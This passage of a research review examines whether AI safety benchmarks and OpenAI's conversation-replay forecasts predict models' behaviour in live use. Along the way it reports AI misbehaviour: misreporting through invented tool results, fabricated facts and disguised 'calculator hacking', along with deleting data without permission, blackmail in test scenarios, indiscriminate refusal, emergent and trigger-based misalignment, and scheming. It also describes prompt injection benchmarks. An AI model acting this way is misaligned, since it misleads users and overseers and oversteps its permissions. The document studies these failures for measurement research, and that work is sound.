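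Results from the Latin American bank Nubank are more encouraging. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) plots changes in test failures against changes in customer satisfaction for versions of an agent that handles questions about card deliveries. The two versions that reduced failures most, by 20 to 25 points from the original, also raised satisfaction most, by about 37 points. Another version improved only slightly on both measures.

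This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The bank used test scores to screen out unpromising versions before they reached customers, and Gupta and colleagues do not report correcting for noise. Successive versions also added tools, written procedures and in some cases a new underlying model, so the correlation could partly reflect general progress, as in the pooling example. Each domain had its own tests, and the relation between failures and satisfaction varied between domains. For debt management, failures fell by 3.5 points and satisfaction rose by 40. For credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5.

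Counting how often a test predicts the right direction can also be misleading, because companies tend to test changes they expect to work, and people who compile collections of A/B tests tend to pick successes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) calculates that in such collections, an AI judge that always prefers the changed version of a web page would be right about 75% to 85% of the time, though its answers would not help anyone choose between versions.

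### What the data for a safety test would look like

Nobody appears to have published a comparable analysis of safety tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) argues that consequential safety claims need evidence that scores predict behaviour, and that safety evaluation has barely begun to provide it.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four, though only two of the changes, both increases, were clearly larger than noise. These results are only part of the data needed to predict the effect of a change to an AI system, because they don't include behaviour in real use.

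OpenAI has published the effect of one ChatGPT update on both test results and live use. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance on test prompts related to psychosis rose from 27% to 92%, which means 89% fewer failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that responses that did not fully comply with the company's own standards fell by 65% in live mental health conversations. Both results improved, but a single update provides only one comparison between a change in test results and a change in live use.

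Williams and colleagues come closest to testing whether changes in test scores predict changes in live use. For three successive model releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, they report the failure rate on prompts that had previously led models to misbehave and the rate in live ChatGPT conversations. Across the 27 pairs of changes in their figures, the change in the test rate explains about a fifth of the variance in the change in the live rate (R-squared of about 0.20). The two rates moved in the same direction at all three releases for hateful content, but in opposite directions at the first two for sexual content.

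The 0.20 is not a usable estimate of trial-level surrogacy because the 27 pairs come from only three system changes. The calculation also pools different harms and does not account for noise, and the live rates come from comparisons over time instead of randomised experiments.

A proper dataset would have one row for each system change, covering one harm in one deployment domain. Here are four invented rows for clinical advice, with standard errors after the ± signs.

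| Change | Kind | Effect on harmful answers per 100 test prompts | Effect on harmful answers per 100,000 conversations | Source of the outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule for dosage questions | Prompt edit | −1.2 ± 0.4 | −12 ± 10 | A/B test |
| Shorter answers | Prompt edit | −0.8 ± 0.4 | +9 ± 10 | A/B test |
| New model | Model upgrade | −3.0 ± 0.4 | −20 ± 10 | Before and after release |
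| Rejected model | Model upgrade | +4.1 ± 0.4 | Missing | Never released |

The method needs data like the two prompt edits, but many more of them. The new model belongs in a separate analysis, and its apparent effect in use could be due to a change in what patients asked.

The developer would also have to choose the test in advance. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model that, after extra training on maths problems, looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that the target outcome must be independent of the proxy (here, the test). If the same AI judge scored both the test answers and the live conversations, and marked the new version down for its style, the measured rate of harm would rise in both, and the test would appear to predict the outcome.

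The number of conversations needed is large but manageable for a big company. If a harm occurs in 30 of every 100,000 conversations and changes typically shift that rate by a third, each version needs about 60,000 conversations to measure the shift with a standard error of 10 per 100,000. That would give a reliability of 0.5, the same as in Schultzberg's example. For 200 changes, with two versions compared for each, the total is 24 million conversations in each domain. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, which was enough conversations for each release but too few releases. The three changes between those deployments took about seven months, and at that pace 100 model upgrades would take about 19 years. Prompt edits are more frequent, but a relation estimated from them may not hold for model upgrades.

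Developers seldom release a version that does badly on safety tests, so their records mostly contain versions that passed. This can make a test look either weaker or stronger than it is. In an example Schultzberg gives of the latter, the true R-squared is 0.6, and the records include only changes with above-average scores. Those scores vary so little that the usual correction subtracts more noise than the data contain, and the estimate comes out as 1. A developer can correct for this if it knows exactly how it screened the changes.

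The developer could observe the missing outcome directly only by giving some patients a model that it expects to be more harmful. It could instead have the rejected model answer past conversations, so that no patient would see the answers. Williams and colleagues did this with models before release. But people adapt to a new model by writing different prompts, and *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues that comparing models on a fixed set of prompts is therefore not enough to predict the result of a live experiment.

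## Whether different safety tests measure one common trait

In the example above, a developer needed 24 million conversations to learn how one test relates to one harm in one deployment domain. Developers could avoid most of that work if a single trait, such as a general tendency to behave well, drove a model's behaviour everywhere. They could measure the trait with a few tests and use it to predict behaviour in untested domains.

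### The one-factor model

Psychologists developed the standard model of such a trait for mental tests, because people who do well at vocabulary also tend to do well at arithmetic and puzzles. Applied to AI systems, it describes every measure of safe behaviour, whether a test score or a record from real use, as

measure = λ × G + a part specific to that measure,

where G is the system's level of the common trait. If every quantity is scaled to have a variance of 1, the loading λ is the correlation between the measure and the trait. The specific parts are unrelated to one another, so the correlation between any two measures is the product of their loadings.

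Suppose a core test has a loading of 0.7, and behaviour in a domain such as clinical advice has a loading of 0.5. The two then correlate at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If the developer averages k such tests, the correlation becomes

0.5 × 0.7√k / √(1 + (k − 1) × 0.7²),

which is about 0.45 for four tests.

| Tests averaged | Correlation with behaviour in the domain | Chance that the better-scoring of two systems is also safer in the domain |
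|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 67% |

(The last column assumes that scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve.) Averaging the tests helps because their specific parts cancel out. But behaviour in the domain also has a specific part, which none of these tests measures, so adding more of them cannot raise the correlation above 0.5. Even a perfect measure of the trait would leave three quarters of the variation between systems in that domain unexplained.

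The domain's loading therefore matters more than the number of tests. Researchers can estimate the tests' loadings from the correlations among the tests, but they need data from real use to estimate a domain's loading. Studies that only compare tests with one another can show whether a common trait is plausible, but not how strongly it affects behaviour in a clinic, for example.

### Evidence for a general factor

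In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including flattery, privacy protection and sabotage. In one scenario, a user claims experience with start-ups and presses the model to drop a correct criticism of a business. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each response from 1 to 5.

The correlations between behaviours averaged 0.54, as expected if the measures had loadings of about 0.73 on a single factor, and about 95% of them were positive. The largest component accounted for 60% of the variation between models, and the next largest for 8%. Only self-preservation did not fit the pattern, with a loading of −0.11.

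This is probably the best evidence for a common trait, but some of the agreement could have other causes. The same judge scored all 37 behaviours, so a bias toward one model's style would raise all of that model's scores. Petrova and Burden add that developers may train for many of these behaviours at once. Their study also covered fewer models than behaviours, which ruled out some standard statistical checks.

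*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found less evidence of a common trait in eight existing benchmarks, most of which had their own scoring methods. Across 134 models, a single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and a factor labelled "contextual harm". Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

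One of the eight benchmarks consists of harmless requests that look dangerous, and models score higher on it by answering them. Its scores correlated at about −0.7 with those on benchmarks of harmful requests, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A developer could therefore raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse indiscriminately.

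Refusal on its own looks like a single trait. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed one multilingual benchmark of harmful requests and found that one dimension dominated, so models that refused one kind of harmful request usually refused the others. A test of refusals on some topics could plausibly predict refusals on others, but these results give little reason to expect it to predict truthfulness.

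### Benchmarks that rank models differently

Three studies from 2026 compared safety benchmarks directly. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target.

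Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results. Four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25, so the four benchmarks agreed slightly less than expected by chance, though well within the range of normal random variation (p = 0.94). Grok 4.20, for example, was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

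Two of the four sets of results are doubtful, however. On InjecAgent, attackers never succeeded against 10 of the 11 models, so the benchmark barely ranks them. The AgentDojo results may be reversed, since they show attackers succeeding every time against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), ordinary AgentDojo attacks succeeded at the first attempt no more than 2.2% of the time against any of seven models, most of them newer. On a different injection test, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks succeeded about one time in ten against Claude Opus 4.6, but more than half the time against GPT-5.4.

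Li and colleagues calculate attack success as one minus AgentDojo's security score, so misreading the direction of that score would reverse the ranking. They argue that the results are genuine because models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but the rankings would be just as consistent if the score were reversed. If they did misread it, correcting the published rates gives a W between 0.45 and 0.56, depending on how one handles ties. That would be moderate agreement, partly because Grok would then be the worst model on all four benchmarks. Until someone checks the scoring, the W of 0.10 is weak evidence against a common trait.

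In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence. They ran 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of other agents' actions are safe. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest model on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, and nearly the worst on InjecAgent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so this small model may have scored well partly because it was unable to complete some of the tasks.

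Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample of models can easily mislead. In their first seven models, the correlation between AgentHarm and R-Judge was −0.64, which suggested that models that were safer on one test tended to be less safe on the other. With all 18 models, it was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation above +0.5 or below −0.5. Even the result for all 18 is unstable, because leaving out one developer's models could change it to as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39, depending on the developer.

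Tests of similar behaviour agreed much more closely. After adjustment for models' general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate test of whether users can trick models into giving harmful answers. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation fits the finding that refusal is a single trait.

The best-performing model can differ even between tests of the same weakness. In *On Task, Off Track*, attackers tricked Gemini 3.7 Flash into giving wrong answers on language tasks 9.6% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. They succeeded 19.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, which was the hardest model to trick into harmful output (4.1%).

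In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell investigated where such disagreements come from. They took the prompts and scoring methods of five benchmarks, all based on AI companies' usage policies, and tried every combination on 13 open models. A model's measured rate of unsafe answers varied more when they changed the scorer (a standard deviation of 0.155) than when they changed the prompts (0.099), though they call this difference suggestive because they tested so few models. In an extreme case, one benchmark's scorer marked 97% of the answers to its own prompts as unsafe, while another's marked only about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

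The safest and least safe models kept similar ranks across combinations, but one model adapted for finance moved nine places. Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. Their rankings correlated at 0.84 for fraud and 0.85 for adult content, but only 0.29 for privacy, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.39 for hate and harassment.

A benchmark's privacy ranking correlated more strongly with its own rankings for other harms (0.69 on average) than with other benchmarks' privacy rankings. A shared scorer can therefore make different tests appear to measure a common trait.

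### Public chats and the Petri audit

The strongest agreement is between two tests that look very different. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) is an OpenAI study mainly about predicting rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, but it also compares models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned.

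The ranking based on WildChat conversations closely matched published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, which generates long conversations to draw out serious misconduct such as deception or resistance to oversight. For the 11 models covered by both, the rank correlation was 0.97, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The agreement is surprising because many WildChat conversations are very short, and about 3% of the sample contained only a greeting.

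Sheahan and Carroll offer two possible explanations for the agreement between the WildChat and Petri rankings, without choosing between them. Ordinary chats may reveal a broad tendency that also governs behaviour in high-stakes situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about serious misconduct. Ranking models only on the severe failures in Petri, and comparing that ranking with the one from WildChat, would help show which explanation is right.

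The comparison has other weaknesses. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have scored other OpenAI models too favourably. The ranking hardly changed with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some model names in the Petri chart from release dates. Both methods showed similar trends over time, so general improvement in newer models may explain some of the correlation.

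A one-factor model can produce both a correlation of 0.97 and Wang and colleagues' 0.22. If single behaviours correlate at 0.22 (loadings of 0.47), two audits that each average 40 such behaviours with equal weight would correlate at 0.92, because averaging removes nearly everything specific to each behaviour. But either audit would correlate at only 0.45 with any one further behaviour. Two broad audits can therefore agree closely on which model is safest overall and still be of little help to a hospital that wants to know which model makes fewer dosing errors.

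### Emergent misalignment

Correlations across models are relevant to claims that compare models, but a developer updating a model needs to know how the update will change its behaviour. In the one-factor model, a change that shifts the common trait changes behaviour in every domain in proportion to that domain's loading on the trait. A change that affects only what is specific to one test, such as an instruction to refuse anything resembling the test's prompts, changes only that test's score. Experiments that alter a model can show which kinds of change spread across domains.

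The best-known example is emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Training on similar code had no such effect when the user had asked for insecure code for a class, so the apparent bad intent seems to have mattered more than the code. A 2026 version in *Nature* reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases.

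Changing one behaviour in GPT-4o changed others, which is stronger evidence for a common cause inside a model than any correlation between benchmarks. This gives some hope that core tests could detect a harmful change made in a domain they don't cover. But the altered GPT-4o still refused most plainly harmful requests, so a core test that measured only refusals could easily have missed the problem. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when a trigger phrase was present, and tests without that phrase would have missed it too.

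The finding also doesn't show that every change spreads. Instructing Model A to give shorter answers made its clinical advice worse by removing warnings, but there is no reason to expect the same instruction to make it deceptive or careless with code. Many harms in real use probably also have causes specific to the task.

### General capability as a rival explanation

Scores on different safety tests might also correlate because the tests all partly measure how capable a model is. A more capable model makes fewer factual mistakes and follows complicated instructions more reliably, which can raise its score on many safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues warned in *Safetywashing* (2024) that developers could present such gains as progress on safety. Petrova and Burden recount that scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose strongly with capability. Scores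 on MACHIAVELLI, which tests for unethical behaviour and power-seeking in text games, fell as capability increased.

In Petrova and Burden's own data, the general factor correlated at 0.72 with an index of capability across the 19 models that had an index score, so capability would account for about half of the variation in the factor. If capability is related to each behaviour only through that factor, the average correlation between behaviours would fall from 0.54 to about 0.36 among equally capable models. Something besides capability therefore seems to connect the behaviours, but much less strongly than the 0.54 average suggests.

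Wang and colleagues measured capability with two exams of general and scientific knowledge, and found that its relation to behaviour depended on the outcome measured. More knowledgeable models completed more customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding such behaviour). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the panel from 21 models to 40, and the data are consistent with either a real reversal or no relation. A developer who assumes that more capable models are safer in every domain could still be wrong about the direction of the relation in some of them.

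The developer may be a more important common cause than capability. Among models from the same company, the correlations between capability and the two safety outcomes that Wang and colleagues measured on the larger panel averaged close to zero. After adjustment for capability, the company that built a model accounted for about a third of the variation in blackmail and leaking, and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). These figures come from seven companies with only a few models each, but they fit the idea that careful developers produce models that do well on several tests.

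If that is the main reason for a correlation, the correlation may help a hospital choose between vendors. It would be much less useful to a vendor choosing between two versions of its own model, because both come from the same developer.

### Shortening a benchmark

Some recent work does make a few test questions stand in for thousands, but within a single benchmark. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the usual version, the probability that a model gives a safe answer to a question is

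1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's level of the trait that the benchmark measures, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates models. Take two questions with difficulty 0, and two models with θ of 1 and −1. If a is 2, the models answer safely 88% and 12% of the time. If a is 0.5, they do so 62% and 38% of the time. The first question is far more informative, so a tester can save money by choosing questions like it. An adaptive test goes further by picking each new question according to the model's earlier answers.

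Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried choosing questions adaptively on six safety benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen questions ranked models in nearly the same order as all 5,694 did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The gains were smaller on the other benchmarks. On HarmBench, 17 of 400 questions were enough, but a random 17 did just as well. On SafetyBench, the adaptive method had not reached a correlation of 0.90 after 3,000 questions.

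These savings make it practical to test every update, but they don't make the benchmark any more relevant to another domain. Suppose a full benchmark correlates at 0.35 with harm in clinical use, and a short version correlates at 0.91 with the full one. The short version should then correlate at about 0.32 with clinical harm, if whatever it leaves out is unrelated to clinical harm. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also states that a reduced test does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

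Both studies also separate benchmarks to some degree. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted a separate trait for each of their six benchmarks, and note that a model may resist direct harmful requests but not prompt injection. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* built three 25-question tests, one for each of its factors. When it used one test with questions from all eight benchmarks instead, the rank correlation with the full TruthfulQA results fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

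### Why agreement between tests is not enough

Safety tests can be useful even if their results disagree. Blood pressure predicts strokes and viral load predicts the progression of HIV, even if the two measures are unrelated. Similarly, a test of dosing advice might predict harm in a clinic and a test of prompt injection might predict harm in agentic coding, even if the two tests rank models differently. Wang and colleagues therefore do not treat the disagreement they found as evidence that any of the benchmarks is invalid. The disagreement only rules out substituting one benchmark for another when ranking models.

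Agreement between tests also does not show that they predict behaviour in real use. The tests may agree because they share a scorer, or because models recognise them as tests. Measures can also agree and be wrong, as in the Swedish whooping cough trial, where both antibody markers favoured the vaccine that protected children less well.

Evidence that one test predicts harm doesn't automatically extend to another test that agrees with it. If two tests correlate at r, and the first correlates at a with safe behaviour in a domain, the second test's correlation with that behaviour can lie anywhere in the range

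ar ± √((1 − a²)(1 − r²)).

If two tests correlate at 0.8 and the first has a correlation of 0.5 with behaviour in the domain, the second test's correlation with that behaviour can be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. The second test could be an excellent predictor or a slightly misleading one, and only data from the domain could show which.

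## How well safety tests have predicted behaviour after release

OpenAI has published data on how well safety tests predicted behaviour after release in one domain, ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues used two kinds of pre-release test to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then checked those forecasts against the models' behaviour in use.

### The forecasts and the outcome

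The 1.3 million conversations came from four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. An AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, flagged responses in each category, and the outcome was the number of flagged responses per 100,000.

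The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, and revised them on 20 April after improving the method. People were using GPT-5.4 by then, but nobody on the team looked at its misbehaviour rates until 21 April.

The sample left out business customers, developers who build products on the models, and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A hospital's advice service or a bank's support agent would normally belong to one of these groups, so the results cover little beyond consumer chat.

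### Conventional tests

The conventional tests, called Challenging Prompts, cover nine categories of disallowed content and reuse prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI uses these tests in its launch decisions, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of a change by checking whether the new model failed a test more or less often than the previous one. Over the three releases, the live rate of a harm rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The predictions were correct in 7 of them, about what chance would produce. With so few cases, the tests' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 25% to 81%.

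Three of the six wrong predictions involved extremism. Every model passed every extremism prompt, so the test could not detect a change. Excluding extremism, the tests predicted behaviour correctly in 7 of 10 cases.

GPT-5.1 failed more often than GPT-5 on all of the other eight tests, and GPT-5.2 failed less often than GPT-5.1 on all eight. In live use, however, four of the eight harms became more common with GPT-5.1 and four became less common. With GPT-5.2, three became more common and five became less common. The tests seem to have measured a general difference between models, like the common trait in the one-factor model, but missed much of what was specific to each harm.

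Williams and colleagues also used test failure rates to predict how often GPT-5.4 would produce each harm in live use. For each harm, they fitted a line relating the logarithm of the test failure rate to the logarithm of the live rate for the three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and some of the predictions were far off. GPT-5.4 never failed the test for non-violent wrongdoing (help with crimes such as fraud), so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 11.4.

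### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues propose a different method, deployment simulation. They take real conversations with the previous model, remove its last response, and have the new model write a replacement. Their forecast is the share of replacements that a grader flags. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the change was large.

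The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged responses per 100,000. No conventional test covered the last three behaviours. "Fabricated facts" means presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates otherwise, and "calculator hacking" means using a web browser to do arithmetic while appearing to have searched for the answer.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast from the conventional test | Forecast from replay | GPT-5.4 in use |
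|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Invented tool results | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | – | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Forecasts based on replay were closer to the outcomes than those based on conventional tests for six of the nine harms that both methods covered (p = 0.047). That p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because Williams and colleagues found and corrected an error in the test-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes. They say the result should not be called confirmatory.

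The 12 out of 13 figure also overstates replay's advantage. Across all 27 changes, large and small, replay predicted the direction correctly for 20 and the tests for 16. Three of those four extra correct predictions were for extremism. For the other eight harms, replay was right on 17 of 24 changes and the tests on 16. Some of the small changes are probably noise, though, so predicting them correctly matters less.

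Replay's predictions for sexual content, usually the most common of the nine harms, were wrong at all three releases. With all nine harms included, the R-squared between predicted and actual changes was about 0.20 for the conventional tests and 0.09 for replay. Excluding sexual content raises it to about 0.32 for the tests and 0.74 for replay. Replay therefore appears to be the better predictor for most harms, but the evidence comes from only three releases.

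### The forecast that nothing would change

Overall, replay was no more accurate than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the old one. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

The scoring rule measures how improbable the observed counts would be if the forecast were right, so the most common behaviours have the most influence. Replay gained a lot by predicting the rise in invented tool results and lost about as much by predicting a fall in fabricated facts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that removing personal details from conversations may create false alarms for fabricated facts. If so, the overall comparison depends heavily on a count that includes false alarms.

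Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, replay's predictions correlated with live rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare, so a simple forecast of no change can also correlate well with live rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the forecast of no change.

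Williams and colleagues reply that replay did better on large changes, which matter more. It was closer than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Their argument has some merit, because a forecast of no change can never reveal a new problem. But a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change, and has to decide whether to believe replay when it predicts a large change.

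According to the published rates, replay predicted that eight behaviours would become at least 1.5 times more or less common in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2. It was right about the direction for five. It predicted that the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) would become less common, but they became more common. The worst error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

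Comparing two replays avoids part of this problem because errors that affect both models in the same way cancel out. In replays, the harassment rate barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (37.6 and 36.5 per 100,000), which is much closer to what happened in actual use. Replay is therefore better for estimating how a rate changes between models than for estimating the rate itself.

### Why replay missed

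A replay can be wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay environment differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations people had with it after release. That replay uses the same model and conversations as live use, so apart from chance, any gap between its rate and the live rate comes from the environment.

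Suppose that replaying GPT-5.2's conversations predicts 10 flagged responses per 100,000, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 12, and the live rate is 36. The difference in conversations then accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 3, so the live rate is 3.6 times the forecast.

In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must have contributed at least a factor of eight to the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live product. They have since fixed this software.

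This is fairly good news for replay, because engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the conversations came from the same product over a few months. A new model that attracted different users or had new tools could produce much larger conversation errors.

Tool use is also hard to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to programs, files and websites that have changed since the original task, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. At first, a judge comparing a replay with the original mistook the replay for the original 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had access to the original task, the code, past tool responses and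 read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Replay measures the outcome itself

Replay directly samples the outcome it is meant to predict, using conversations from the same domain and the same grader that later scores live use. Its successes therefore don't show that a small set of core tests can stand in for behaviour in other domains. A developer who wanted forecasts for clinical advice would need a large sample of clinical conversations, and a domain that opens after release has no past conversations to replay.

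The evidence on core tests comes from Challenging Prompts, where prediction was easier than in most cases because the prompts came from OpenAI's live traffic and each test was compared with the same kind of harm in use. Using a test of refusals to predict dosing errors in a hospital would be harder. However, the prompts were ones that earlier models had failed, so they may not predict the behaviour of a new model with different weaknesses well. A better-designed test might predict more.

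Replay could help developers find such a test. They could run replays on every candidate model, including rejected ones, and check which core tests predict the results. This would cover many more system changes than OpenAI's three releases. Before relying on the core tests alone, developers would then only need to check them against replays in each domain and occasionally against live behaviour.

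Replay has other advantages over conventional tests. Models rarely mistake replayed conversations for tests, and replay can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before the model's release. However, OpenAI's replays can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI describes the method as a complement to adversarial testing.

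OpenAI also judged its own method with its own graders. The team had validated these graders for earlier safety reports, but if a grader makes the same mistake in both the replay and live use, the forecast still looks accurate. An outside group would need access to private conversations to check this fully.

### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

OpenAI has continued to publish replay forecasts, but has not yet built a record of forecasts checked against behaviour after release. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the replay software had changed too much for the GPT-5.5 forecasts to be fairly compared with actual behaviour.

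The new software reproduces past behaviour more accurately. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the typical estimate for disallowed content was within a factor of 1.2 of the live rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, the replay predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content than for GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. Replay had wrongly predicted the rate of sexual content at three releases in a row, so that forecast would be useful to check.

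OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. The grader flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. These replays were less realistic than the earlier ones, since the judge mistook them for the originals 42.6% of the time. OpenAI cautions that results from staff tasks do not directly measure safety for outside customers.

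### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. This is closer to a true surrogate because it uses one fixed set of old conversations to predict behaviour in current use. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the results with rates in live ChatGPT use.

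Forecasts based on WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons. That is clearly better than chance (p = 0.0025), but in the one-factor model a correlation of only about 0.42 would produce the same result. The forecasts would be a weak basis for choosing between two vendors.

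Sheahan and Carroll ran a larger version with five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The correlation between WildChat rates and live rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. When they ranked the five models separately for each behaviour, the WildChat and live rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at close to its live rate, even though the conversations predate the model by more than a year.

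Sheahan and Carroll report prediction errors about 37 times larger for six behaviours they associate with agentic work, including invented tool results and false claims to have finished a task, than for the other behaviours. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold they give for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, because six of the eight are the agentic ones. A few extreme misses and a different way of averaging could explain both numbers. It still makes sense that the predictions were worse for agentic behaviours, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools.

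Even these six behaviours were measured in ChatGPT, where agentic work is much less common than in Codex. Nobody has shown that WildChat predicts anything about a coding agent in use. Using old chats to judge such an agent assumes that behaviour in one domain predicts behaviour in another, which is the assumption the core tests are supposed to justify.

### Tests meant to give early warning

A small test can also measure an ability that a model would need before it could do something dangerous. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checks whether two sets of such tests worked. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, built the tests in May 2024 to give early warning of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users.

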